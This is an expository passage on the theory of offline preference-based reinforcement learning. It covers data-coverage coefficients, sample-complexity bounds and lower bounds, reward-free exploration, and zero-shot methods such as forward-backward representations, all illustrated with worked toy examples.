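*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee of this kind against any target policy that the data cover, even if it is not the best policy. This matters when the user's ideal behaviour is rare in the recordings. Suppose policy A has a value of 10 and a coefficient C of 400, policy B has a value of 9 and a coefficient of 4, and the error on a policy is at most 10√(C/n) for n recordings. With 10,000 recordings, the guarantee is 10 − 2 = 8 from A and 9 − 0.2 = 8.8 from B, so the method achieves at least 8.8. With a million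 recordings, A guarantees 9.8 and becomes the more useful target.

### Covering steps and covering whole trajectories

The ratio above concerns single steps, but users usually compare stretches of behaviour. A similar coefficient for whole trajectories is the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the recordings. The two coefficients can differ greatly.

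Suppose a task has three steps and its states do not depend on earlier actions. At each step, the old policy took the newly preferred action one time in ten, independently of its earlier choices. The target policy always takes it. Both policies visit the same states equally often, so the state-action ratio for the preferred action is 1/0.1 = 10. But the old policy took the preferred action at all three steps with probability 0.1³, so the ratio for that trajectory is 1/0.1³ = 1,000.

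| In 1,000 recorded trajectories | Three steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| State-action ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Trajectory ratio | 1,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| Expected examples of the preferred action at each step | 100 | 100 |
| Expected trajectories with the preferred action throughout | 1 | 0.0000001 |

Learning where actions lead depends on the hundred examples at each step, because the value equation can stitch them together. The preference is harder to learn. An answer about a whole trajectory does not identify which steps earned the user's approval, and the recordings almost certainly contain no ten-step trajectory that shows the user exactly what they want.

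### The error that more answers cannot remove

Pace and colleagues analyse both ways of asking described earlier, OPRL's comparisons of recorded clips and Sim-OPRL's comparisons of imagined ones. For recorded clips, they bound the shortfall of a pessimistic method by two terms:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \underbrace{H R_{\max}\, C_T \sqrt{\frac{c_T L_T}{N_o}}}_{\text{transition term}} \;+\; \underbrace{2\alpha\kappa\, C_R \sqrt{\frac{c_R L_R}{N_p}}}_{\text{reward term}}$$

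| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Number of steps in a trajectory |
| R_max | Largest possible return |
| N_o | Number of recorded transitions |
| N_p | Number of comparisons the user makes |
| C_T | How badly the recorded transitions cover the best policy |
| C_R | How badly the recorded pairs cover the best policy, for learning the reward |
| κ | How little an answer can reveal about the size of a difference in return |
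| α | 1 for random pairs, and 1 or less for the most uncertain pairs |
| L_T, L_R | Logarithms that grow with the variety of candidate models and with the confidence required |
| c_T, c_R | Fixed constants |

The coefficient C_T is the largest value, over all candidate models of the dynamics, of a model's average error on the best policy's steps divided by its root-mean-square error on the recorded steps. It can never exceed the largest state-action ratio, and it may be much smaller. For example, if the ball obeys the same physics all over the maze in every candidate model, a wrong guess about friction causes errors wherever the ball was recorded. The recordings can then be used to detect mistakes about places where the ball was rarely recorded.

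Under Bradley–Terry, κ is 2 + e^R + e^−R, where R is the largest possible difference in return. κ is about 5 for R = 1, 150 for R = 5 and 22,000 for R = 10. When one clip is far better than another, the user almost always picks the better one, so their choice is little help in telling whether the gap in return was 8 or 10.

The user can halve the formula's reward term by collecting four times as many answers, but this does not change the transition term. Reducing that term would take more recordings, which an offline user cannot collect.

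Sim-OPRL has the same reward term without α and C_R, because its imagined clips cover the relevant behaviour by design. In the ten-step task above, the user could watch an imagined trajectory that takes the preferred action throughout, because the recordings show where that action leads at every step. The recordings must still cover the best policy's transitions.

The two terms also interact. Write ε for the error that the user will accept and ε_T for the error due to the dataset. The number of answers that Sim-OPRL needs is then on the order of

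$$N_p \sim \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose the target is an error of 0.2. If the dataset's own error is 0.1, the answers have to bring the rest of the error down to 0.1, and 1/0.1² is 100. If the dataset's error is 0.15, only 0.05 is left, and 1/0.05² is 400. A dataset that is slightly worse therefore quadruples the number of answers. At 0.19 the user would need a hundred times as many as at 0.1, and at 0.2 or above the formula promises nothing.

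Pace and colleagues point out that a policy can still beat this limit by luck. In their example, one action leads to a good outcome 80 per cent of the time and another does so 40 per cent of the time. The estimate from the data is 50 per cent for both, but it is less certain for the better action, so the low estimate is 10 per cent for the better action and 40 per cent for the worse one. A pessimistic method with the true reward therefore picks the worse action. Without any information about the reward, both low estimates are zero, and the method may pick the better action by chance when it breaks the tie.

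### What happened when the dataset changed

Pace and colleagues tested the trade-off by varying the recordings in their star-shaped toy problem. Sim-OPRL needed more answers when the dataset was small. OPRL with uncertain pairs showed a similar trend, as expected if the trend comes from the transition term.

The experiments also varied the quality of the behaviour policy, from one already optimal for the task, with a density ratio of 1, to one highly suboptimal. Both methods generally needed fewer answers when the recordings were closer to optimal. Tests on datasets of varying quality for the simulated running robot led to the same conclusion.

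The exception was a dataset of perfectly optimal and uniform behaviour, which made the reward hard to learn even though its coverage was as good as possible by the usual measure. If every clip shows the same behaviour, every pair has the same return, and under Bradley–Terry either answer is equally likely. The user's answers then reveal nothing about the reward, however many questions are asked. Imagined clips probably help little, because the penalty for unreliable transitions keeps them close to the one behaviour in the data.

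In a toy problem this hardly matters, since imitating perfect recordings would already solve the task. But behaviour in real archives is often uniform because someone optimised it for the *old* preference. A factory robot's logs might show the same fast movement a million times. They would not include the gentle movement a new user wants, or enough variety for the user to express that preference. The toy results suggest that the most useful archive contains both good behaviour for the new preference and worse behaviour to compare it with.

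### When covering every step is not enough

The method that Zhan and colleagues analyse, called FREEHAND, learns from a fixed set of compared trajectories:

1. Fit a reward function to the answers, in the usual way.
2. Keep every candidate reward function that explains the answers almost as well as the best one.
3. Score each policy by its advantage over some reference behaviour, under whichever remaining reward makes that advantage smallest. Choose the policy with the highest score.

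Comparing with a reference cancels any constant added to every return, which cannot be determined from the answers. If the reference is the recorded behaviour, the guarantee also implies that, with high probability, the chosen policy does at least as well as the recordings under the new preference. This basic version assumes known dynamics. A second version estimates them from the compared trajectories and adds a term for transition errors, similar to the one above.

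FREEHAND's reward can depend on the whole trajectory, so it could in principle represent "visit the left corner once, then stay away", which OPRL's step-by-step reward cannot. This generality can make the coverage condition harder to meet. FREEHAND's coefficient compares a candidate reward's errors on the target policy's trajectories with its errors on the compared pairs. The number of answers needed grows with the square of this coefficient, which in the worst case equals the trajectory ratio. In the ten-step task, that worst case would multiply the number of answers by 10 billion. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, the coefficient can be far smaller, because an error in a weight affects many trajectories at once.

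Zhan and colleagues also prove that covering each step separately does not always suffice, even when the true reward is a plain sum over steps. Their proof uses an abstract problem with two actions. Imagine a drinks machine that either adds milk or doesn't, then either adds sugar or doesn't. Its recorded state shows only which of these two steps comes next. Half of the recorded drinks have milk but no sugar, and the other half have sugar but no milk.

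Each of the four choices appears in half the drinks, so the state-action ratio is at most 2 for any policy. Suppose one user gives a point for each ingredient added, and another gives a point for each ingredient left out. Both users give every recorded drink exactly 1 point, so both answer every comparison at random.

| Drink | Recorded? | Score with the user who likes additions | Score with the user who dislikes them |
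|---|---|---|---|
| Milk only | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Sugar only | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Milk and sugar | No | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | No | 0 | 2 |

No number of answers about these recordings can distinguish the two users. Any policy a method chooses scores at least one point below the best drink for one of them. The trajectory ratio does reveal the problem, because it is infinite for a policy that makes either of the unrecorded drinks.

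A second lower bound shows that, in FREEHAND's general setting, any method's error guarantee must depend on the trajectory ratio to some extent. When the trajectory ratio is C and the number of comparisons N is large, no method can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of √((C − 1)/N). FREEHAND's own guarantee depends on C and N in nearly the same way.

These limits apply to comparisons of recorded trajectories. Sim-OPRL could instead have the user compare an imagined drink that has both ingredients with one that has neither. The dynamics in this example are trivial, so the imagined drinks would be accurate, and a few answers would probably be enough to learn the user's preference.

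### When covering every step is enough

A more recent result seems at first to contradict the drinks example. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a guarantee for comparisons of whole recorded trajectories that depends only on the state-action ratio. Apart from logarithms, errors in the models and a term that shrinks with longer training, the shortfall is at most on the order of

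$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{\alpha_C}}\left[H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{c_C H C_{sa}}{n}}\right]$$

Here C_sa is the state-action ratio for the best policy and n is the number of comparisons. The constants α_C and c_C depend on the preference model and the length of the task.

The algorithm, OPAC, alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. To evaluate the policy, it finds a reward function and a value function that fit the user's answers, roughly satisfy the value equation, and give the policy the lowest possible value relative to the recorded actions. It then improves the policy by making actions with higher values more likely. After many rounds, it picks one of the resulting policies at random and uses it for a whole episode.

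One of the two assumptions that account for the difference in coverage is that the reward adds up over steps. This rules out preferences that depend on a combination of steps. Ren and Xie show that the amount of data needed for such preferences can grow exponentially with the length of the task. FREEHAND allows these preferences, so its coverage condition must account for them.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the users in the drinks example have additive rewards. The other assumption is that both trajectories in every pair come independently from one *Markov* behaviour policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The drinks data violates this assumption because the recorded machine adds sugar exactly when it has left out the milk, even though its state does not show whether it added milk.

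Suppose instead that the machine decides on milk and sugar by separate coin flips. The state-action ratio is still 2, but all four drinks now appear equally often. In one pair out of eight, one drink has both ingredients and the other has neither. Under Bradley–Terry, the user who likes additions prefers the drink with both 88 per cent of the time, and the other user prefers it 12 per cent of the time. A modest number of answers is enough to tell the two users apart.

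The general argument rests on an inequality. Let g be the error in a reward model's total for a trajectory. Then

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g]\big)^2 \le H\, C_{sa}(\pi)\, \mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(g)$$

where μ is now the behaviour policy. If the reward model misjudges how the target policy compares with the recordings, the left side is large. Its errors must then also vary between recorded trajectories, where comparisons can expose them. With coin flips, taking g as the difference between the two users' scores gives 2, 0, 0 and −2 for the four drinks, with a variance of 2. For a policy that always adds both, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In the original drinks data, g is zero for every recorded drink, so the right side is zero and the inequality fails.

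The same inequality applies to FREEHAND. If rewards are additive and the data come from a single Markov behaviour policy, it limits the square of FREEHAND's coefficient to half of H × C_sa. In the ten-step task, that is 50 instead of 10 billion. The two papers' conclusions about coverage therefore differ because of their assumptions, and would still differ if both had used the same algorithm.

Ren and Xie also assume that their candidate functions include the true reward and that their value functions can represent the results of the value equation. Zhan and colleagues make the first assumption too. These conditions matter for neural networks, but they do not explain the drinks example, where a small table can represent every possible reward and value.

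### How far the step-by-step guarantee reaches

The assumption that a single Markov behaviour policy produced the old data is a strong one. The drinks could easily have come from two members of staff, one who always adds milk and one who always adds sugar. Many archives mix sources, including the medium-replay and medium-expert robot datasets discussed earlier. The theorem no longer rules out trouble when sources are mixed, although trouble also requires the reward model's errors to cancel within the recorded trajectories.

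Adding information to the state does not solve the problem. If the state includes whether the drink already contains milk, the machine's behaviour becomes Markov, but the step "add sugar to a drink with milk" is missing from the data, so the state-action ratio is infinite. In general, if each state contains the whole history, covering states and actions is as strong a requirement as covering trajectories.

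The constants deserve attention too. Ren and Xie let a number γ set how strongly a difference in return affects the user's answer. From their definition,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_C} = \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\big(2 + e^{\gamma H} + e^{-\gamma H}\big)$$

With γ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this is about 44 for three steps and 44,000 for ten. The number of answers in the bound grows roughly in proportion to this value, so the guarantee avoids the exponential growth of the trajectory ratio but has another exponential factor. FREEHAND has a similar factor in κ. The exponential growth comes from the worst case, in which one trajectory earns the maximum reward at every step and the other earns nothing. If people respond to the average reward per step, so that γ = 1/H, the value for ten steps falls to about 1,000 and grows only with the square of H.

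Even without these constants, the theoretical numbers are large. Ren and Xie first study an easier case, in which each trajectory comes with a noisy score for its total reward, and the number of trajectories needed is on the order of H⁴C_sa/ε². For ten steps, a ratio C_sa of 10 and an error of 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, this is 100,000. They prove that the H⁴ factor is unavoidable in this case, whereas the known lower bound grows as H³ when the data include a reward for every step. Experiments in which ten comparisons were enough involve easier problems than these worst cases, so the theorems are a better guide to how the need for data grows than to how many questions a particular user will face.

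The theorem also counts only the trajectories in the compared pairs, so a large archive of unjudged recordings does not improve its bound. The bound from Pace and colleagues counts recorded transitions and answers separately, so it fits the typical reuse problem better in this respect.

Comparing single actions is another way to avoid the trajectory ratio. Zhan and colleagues consider a user who sees one state and chooses between two actions according to how good the future would be after each. It is then enough for the data to cover the states and actions of the best policy and for the alternatives shown to include every action. The constant no longer has to grow exponentially with the total return, because two actions in the same state usually differ in value by much less than two whole trajectories do. Their proof also assumes that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare.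 The main drawback is that the user has to foresee the consequences of an action instead of watching them in a clip.

### Estimating coverage in practice

None of these coefficients can be computed directly from an archive. The best policy depends on a preference the user has not yet fully expressed. With continuous states such as position and speed, almost no state occurs twice, so estimating the density of the recordings is itself difficult. C_T and C_R also involve every candidate model, including those nobody has trained. Pace and colleagues call these coefficients challenging to measure, and instead report the accuracy of their fitted transition and reward models.

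A dynamics model's accuracy is easy to compute but can mislead, because it is averaged over the recordings rather than over the target policy's behaviour. Suppose a model is right about 99 per cent of recorded transitions, but the new preference leads the robot to spend half its time in the situations where the model is wrong. The model then fails on half the robot's steps. Those situations make up 1 per cent of the recordings and half of the target policy's behaviour, so the concentrability ratio is at least 50.

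Simple counts work when there are few states. For example, a hospital could count how often doctors gave a certain drug to patients in a certain condition. If a recommendation system logged the probability of each item it showed, its operator can compute the ratio for the actions exactly. The operator still has to estimate the ratio for the states, since a new policy may bring users into situations that the old one rarely produced.

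For larger problems, a more relevant proxy is Sim-OPRL's penalty for disagreement between dynamics models, summed along the path a proposed policy would take. Pace and colleagues prove that the penalised value is a lower bound on the true value if the penalty is at least as large as the model's error. The total penalty therefore gives a rough measure of coverage for that policy, in the same units as the return. Suppose one policy has a predicted return of 80 with a penalty of 5, and another has a predicted return of 95 with a penalty of 60. The prediction for the second policy depends mostly on transitions that the data cover poorly.

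The penalty does not account for mistakes that all the models share. Pace and colleagues also note that the exact margins their theory requires cannot be estimated, so they set the penalty strengths by hand. The result can help rank policies, but it is not a formal guarantee.

The drinks example suggests a separate check of whether the data cover enough to learn the preference. This involves training several reward models that fit the user's answers equally well, then looking for two that rank all the recorded clips alike but assign very different returns to a proposed policy. To choose between those two models, the user would have to judge an imagined clip or state the preference in some other way. As with the dynamics models, finding no such disagreement is only weak evidence that the coverage is adequate.

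## What can no method recover from a fixed dataset?

Every guarantee so far requires the data to cover the target policy in some way, and a better algorithm cannot make up for missing coverage. For example, a delivery robot stands in a hallway with three doors. All 10,000 recordings show it opening the left door and entering a storeroom, as its old job required. A new user wants it to go to the terrace. One of the other two doors leads to the terrace, and the other leads to a flight of stairs that would damage the robot.

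| Door | Recordings | Reward in world 1 | Reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10,000 | 0 (storeroom) | 0 (storeroom) |
| Middle | 0 | 1 (terrace) | −2 (stairs) |
| Right | 0 | −2 (stairs) | 1 (terrace) |

The recordings look the same in both worlds, so any learning method must choose the same policy in both. Suppose that policy opens the middle door with probability p and the right door with probability q. Its value is p − 2q in world 1 and q − 2p in world 2. These values add up to −(p + q), which is at most zero, so in at least one world the policy earns zero or less while the best policy would earn 1. More recordings of the left door would not change this. A pessimistic method keeps using the left door, so the robot stays safe but never reaches the terrace.

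The user's judgments don't help either. In the drinks example, the consequences of every action were clear and only the preference was unknown, so the user's judgment of an imagined clip could reveal it. Here the preference is clear, but a dynamics model's prediction of what is behind the doors would be a guess. The missing fact has to come from outside the dataset, perhaps from a floor plan or from someone who knows the building.

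### The price of collecting data blindly

The obvious remedy is to record more varied behaviour in the first place. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well this can work if someone must fix the behaviour policy before learning anything about the environment. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they prove that even the best such policy may need a number of episodes on the order of

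$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

to guarantee a shortfall below ε. With 4 actions, 11 states and 10 steps, the numerator is 4¹⁰, or about one million.

The proof uses a chain of ten states and a dead end. In each state of the chain, one action leads forward and the other three lead to the dead end for the rest of the episode. In the tenth state, the right action earns a noisy reward that averages +2ε in one world and −2ε in the other. The two worlds are otherwise identical, so only episodes with all ten right actions provide evidence of which world the data came from. A policy that acts at random produces such an episode once in 1,048,576 on average, and many are needed because the reward is noisy. For ε = 0.1, a noise level of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the proof gives a minimum of about 21 million episodes.

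A learner that can choose its actions as it goes needs far fewer episodes, because it can return to a state it has just discovered. It tries the actions in the first state until one leads forward, then repeats that action in later episodes and experiments in the second state. It finds the whole chain in at most 40 episodes, and needs about 70 more visits to the end to determine the sign of the reward with 95 per cent confidence. A simulator that can start in any state also removes the need for exponentially many samples.

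The exponent contains a minimum because the chain needs a new state for every step and cannot be longer than the episode. With a thousand states and three steps, the numerator is 4³, or 64. Xiao and colleagues note that the problem is tractable if either the number of states or the number of steps stays small.

Choosing uniformly at random is the best blind policy in this worst case, because the action that leads forward could always be the one the policy takes least often. If an old system took some action only 10 per cent of the time in each of the ten states, the numerator could be 10¹⁰ instead of 4¹⁰. Xiao and colleagues prove that the bound holds even when the behaviour policy is known to be nearly optimal, within 2ε of the best, because the remaining improvement may lie at the end of such a chain.

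In the reuse problem the user supplies the reward, so its sign would be known. But uncertain transitions can cause the same difficulty. The last action might lead to a good outcome slightly more or slightly less than half the time, and only recordings of that action could show which.

When a task never ends and the goal is the highest average reward, no finite number of episodes is enough in general. An event with a tiny probability per attempt will eventually happen if the policy repeats the attempt forever, and it may determine all later rewards. A dataset of any given size can easily miss that event if its probability is small enough. Discounting avoids this problem because it makes very late rewards negligible.

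### One label for a whole trajectory

Even when the recordings contain every useful action, the labels may carry too little information. Ren and Xie isolate this problem with a task in which both available actions always lead to the same next state, so there are no dynamics to learn. At each of H steps, one action's average reward is higher than the other's by Δ. The recorded actions are chosen at random, which gives a state-action ratio of 2.

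Each trajectory is labeled pass or fail, and the chance of a pass is the average of its step rewards. With ten steps and Δ = 0.2, choosing the better action at one step raises the chance of a pass by only 0.02, whereas the difference would be 0.2 if that step were labeled directly. Detecting a difference one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many trajectories, so with the same number of trajectories the error is about ten times larger. In general, the error in this task grows as H²/√n with one label per trajectory and as H/√n with a label for every step.

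The numbers of trajectories needed for this task therefore differ by a factor of H². The earlier general lower bounds differ by only a factor of H, because the bound for step labels comes from other tasks, which are hard even with a reward at every step.

In this task each good step at least improves the chance of a pass. Some wishes give no partial credit, such as "complete the whole procedure without a single error". Ren and Xie show how hard these can be with what amounts to a combination lock. Each of H steps has one right action out of two, and the outcome is 1 if every action is right and 0 otherwise. Random recordings again have a state-action ratio of 2. But almost every label is 0, and a failed attempt rules out only one of the 2^H combinations. For any method, the expected shortfall on the hardest combination is at least

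$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right)$$

With 20 steps and 100,000 recorded attempts, the shortfall from the best policy, which succeeds every time, is at least 0.20. Getting it below 1/8 takes more than 262,144 attempts. If the record showed which steps had succeeded, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination. A person may therefore help much more by pointing out where an attempt went wrong than by rejecting it as a whole.

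Ren and Xie measure how much information a label loses with the coefficient

$$\kappa = \max_{r \neq r'} \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(R - R')^2\big]}$$

Here r and r′ are two candidate sets of step rewards, R and R′ are the outcomes they imply, and the averages are over the recordings. A large κ means very different step rewards can produce almost the same outcomes. For the 20-step lock, κ is about 10 million. If the outcome were the number of right actions instead, κ would be 1. The paper proves that a polynomial amount of data is enough for learning when κ and a similar coefficient for the value equation are small and the outcome has a structure that the value equation can handle.

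### Knowing the values but not the way

Pessimism makes it possible to learn when the data cover only the best policy, but the positive results also rely on assumptions about the functions that represent values. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) settles an open question about these assumptions. It proves that coverage of the best policy is not enough for learning, even if the learner's candidate functions include the true optimal value function and applying the value equation to any candidate gives another candidate.

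Their counterexample resembles a warehouse where a robot chooses between two corridors. Each corridor leads to a random waypoint from a large set. One corridor's waypoints all lead to dock A, and the other's all lead to dock B. At the dock, the robot presses one of three buttons, but in the recordings it always presses the green one. One of the other two buttons is harmful at both docks, and the data doesn't show which.

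| Dock | Green button (recorded) | Harmless unrecorded button | Harmful unrecorded button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The robot should go to dock B and press the green button. The recordings cover this route well, with a ratio of 2, but it is hard to find out which corridor leads there. Each dock has a button worth 1, so every waypoint has an optimal value of 1, and knowing these values exactly would not help. A robot that guesses the corridor and presses the green button loses a little over 0.5 on average.

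The data contain two clues. The first is that the corridor to dock B gives a noisy immediate reward that is higher by Δ on average, which takes about 1/Δ² recordings to detect. The second is a waypoint that appears both in a recording of a corridor and in a recording of a dock. Because the data consist of separate transitions, finding such a match takes about as many recordings as the square root of the number of waypoints, as in the birthday problem. With Δ = 0.01 and a million waypoints, the first clue takes about 10,000 recordings and the second about 1,000. With a smaller Δ and more waypoints, both numbers can grow without limit, even though the learner has only four candidate value functions.

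Complete trajectories would make this warehouse problem easy, because each one shows a whole route. But Liu and colleagues extend the construction to longer tasks where even complete trajectories aren't enough.

Their paper also lists conditions that make learning possible. One is a large gap in value between the best action and the others, which in the warehouse means a large Δ. Another is that the value functions are linear in known features. Adding a penalty for departing from a reference policy can also work, but the guarantee then applies to a compromise between the user's preference and the reference policy rather than to the user's preference alone.

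Some failures are due to the decision rule rather than the data. Suppose the data leave two possibilities: either option X is worth 1 and option Y is worth 0, or X is worth 0.49 and Y is worth 0.51. One common form of pessimism is to assume the possibility whose best option is worth less. Here that is the second, so the rule chooses Y. This loses 1 if the first possibility is true, whereas choosing X loses at most 0.02 in either case. Liu and colleagues design a rule that makes the safer choice in cases like this, but no rule can solve the warehouse problem when there are too few recordings.

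### Why real problems can be easier

These theorems prove only that some problems in a large class are hard; a typical one may not be. Jiang and Xie give an easy example with one state, two actions and recordings of random actions. Over ten steps there are 1,024 possible action sequences, but they all pass through the same state, so a modest dataset shows what both actions do. The chain is hard because each correct action leads to a new state and each mistake ends the attempt. Random actions do much better in a corridor where mistakes only cause delay. A walker who starts against a wall and steps forward or back with equal probability takes about 100 steps on average to reach a point ten steps away.

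Data from one state can also help us learn about similar states, as in a maze where the same physics applies everywhere. Xiao and colleagues show that their exponential bound also holds for values that are linear in d features, with d in place of the number of states. Describing states with a few good features can therefore make a huge state space manageable, but using many features may not.

Real recordings usually come from people who already know how to do the task. A person making coffee, for example, performs a long sequence of correct actions. This helps a new user if the new task needs some of the same sequences, but it also means that good benchmark results are weak evidence against the lower bounds. Xiao and colleagues examined the benchmarks and report that the promising results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they call an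 unrealistic way to collect data.

Assuming some structure helps by ruling out some of the possible worlds. In the hallway, a learner might assume that doors with railings lead to terraces. If only the middle door has a railing, this assumption rules out world 2 and the robot can act. But if the assumption is false, the robot goes down the stairs. The user cannot use the recordings to check the assumption beforehand, because the robot never opens a door with a railing in them.

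### Collecting data for any later preference

If the collector can experiment first, one dataset can serve preferences that nobody has yet stated. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work into an exploration phase without rewards and a planning phase without new trials. Their method works as follows:

1. For each state and time step, set a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. Use an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
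2. Change these policies so that they act at random once they arrive.
3. Run policies picked at random from the whole collection and record the trajectories.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities from the recordings.
5. When someone supplies a reward, plan with the estimated probabilities.

The method ignores states that every policy has at most a tiny chance of reaching, since they hardly affect any policy's value. In every other state, no policy takes an action more than 2SAH times as often as the recordings do. In the ten-step chain, this limit is 880, compared with a ratio of about a million when the recordings come from random actions.

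Jin and colleagues prove that on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, are enough for any number of later rewards. For this ten-step chain, that is no improvement on blind collection, because H⁵ is already 100,000. The benefit appears on longer chains, since going from ten steps to twenty multiplies the episodes needed for blind collection by about a million and their bound by about 120.

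Any method provably needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, which is S times the requirement for a single reward known in advance. The extra factor arises because the data must be sufficient for every possible reward. Similarly, a fixed number of rolls is enough to estimate a die's average score under one scoring rule, however many sides it has, but an estimate that is accurate under every possible rule requires accurate probabilities for all the sides, so the number of rolls grows with the number of sides.

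Someone who expects only a few later preferences can collect less data. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes serving a limited set of rewards, where the amount of data needed should grow only slowly with the number of rewards, from serving arbitrarily many, including ones chosen to be difficult. For large problems, *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives an algorithm whose data requirement depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports that this algorithm needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes for d features.

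Steier describes reward-free exploration as an investment in coverage, but it requires a collector that is free to explore. Its policies must adapt to what they find and seek out every state that can reasonably be reached, including the bad ones. In the hallway, the method would treat the bottom of the stairs as a goal, just like the terrace. This is acceptable in a simulator and perhaps with a sturdy robot, but a hospital cannot steer patients into every possible condition to see how each treatment works. If the collector leaves out dangerous states and actions, the guarantee no longer covers preferences that require them.

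## Can one model be trained in advance to serve any later preference?

Most of the methods described so far train a new policy for every preference, even though the recordings stay the same. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* instead trains one model in advance on recordings without rewards. When someone later supplies a reward, the model returns a policy after a short calculation. "Zero-shot" means the model gets no practice on the new task.

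### Counting visits instead of rewards

A policy's return depends on how often it visits each state and on the reward for each visit, and a new preference changes only the rewards. Suppose two policies move between three rooms, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If later visits count for less, as later rewards do, each policy makes 10 discounted visits in total.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Return with old reward (1, 0, 0) | Return with new reward (0, −1, 1) |
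|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Policy B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The new reward gives policy A a return of −3 + 1 = −2 and policy B a return of −3 + 6 = 3, so their ranking reverses without any new learning.

The *successor measure* M gives the expected discounted visits to every state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following policy π:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s'\}\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

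An algorithm can learn M from recorded transitions much as it learns values. The visits expected from a state are one visit to that state plus γ times the visits expected from the next state. Like the value equation, this calculation can stitch recordings together.

Knowing the visits of two policies is not enough, because a different policy may be best for the new reward. A full table of visits is also impractical, since with 10,000 states it would need at least 100 million entries for each policy.

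### Compressing the visits

*Successor features* replace the table with a short list of numbers. Each state has d features φ(s), such as a robot's forward speed and body height, and ψ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy. If the reward is a sum of the features weighted by z, φ(s)·z, then the policy's value is ψ·z. For example, totals of 20 for speed and 8 for height, with weights of 1 and −0.5, give a value of 16. A user with a different preference changes only z.

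To find good policies as well as score them, the algorithm draws many random values of z during training. For each one, it learns ψ(s, a, z) and a policy that picks the action with the highest ψ·z. The trained network therefore contains a family of policies, and z determines which one is used. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes successor features and the closely related forward-backward method as the most successful approaches so far.

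*Forward-backward representations*, or FB, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn the features and the policies together. They split the successor measure into two factors:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the recordings spent in state s′. The forward network F summarises where the policy will go, and the backward network B summarises the state it might reach. Both produce lists of d numbers. Putting the product into the formula for Q gives

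$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\big[r(s')\,B(s')\big], \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

The *task vector* z is thus the average of reward × B over the recordings. Suppose the three rooms appear equally often in the recordings, and B is (1, 0, 0) for the first room, (0, 1, 0) for the second and (0, 0, 1) for the third. Because ρ is one third for each room, F for policy A is three times policy A's visits, or (18, 9, 3). The new reward gives z = (0, −1/3, 1/3), so F·z = −3 + 1 = −2, as before.

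Touati and Ollivier proved that if the factorisation is exact and every policy picks the best action for its own z, the method returns an optimal policy for any bounded reward. In practice, d is usually between 50 and a few hundred, the networks are approximate, and the recordings cover only part of the environment.

### From comparisons to a task vector

Someone who compares clips does not supply a reward for each state. The obvious solution is to fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to the comparisons, score the recordings with it, and average the product of B and the predicted reward. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that the rewards learned this way bunched in the middle of the range, and that the resulting policies did substantially worse on two walking-robot tasks than policies based on the true reward.

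They therefore search for z directly. Training keeps the numbers in B roughly uncorrelated and on a common scale, so if the reward is a weighted sum of them, the weights are z itself. Let b(σ) be the average of B over a segment. The predicted chance of the user's choice is then

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{z\cdot b(\sigma^+)}}{e^{z\cdot b(\sigma^+)} + e^{z\cdot b(\sigma^-)}}$$

Suppose z = (1, 0), the chosen segment is at (0.8, 0.2) and the rejected one is at (0.1, 0.6). The exponents are then 0.8 and 0.1, and the probability of that choice is 0.67. The search adjusts z until the answers are probable. It fits only a few hundred numbers, and the problem is convex, so it can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. OPPO also searches for an ideal list of numbers, but its policy learns by reproducing recorded trajectories. In this method, F predicts where actions lead,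 so z can select behaviour that no single recording contains.

The z that fits the answers may be unlike the random ones used in training. In a second version, Yang and colleagues continue training F, B and the policy around the current z. The extra training improves the results, but the method is no longer zero-shot.

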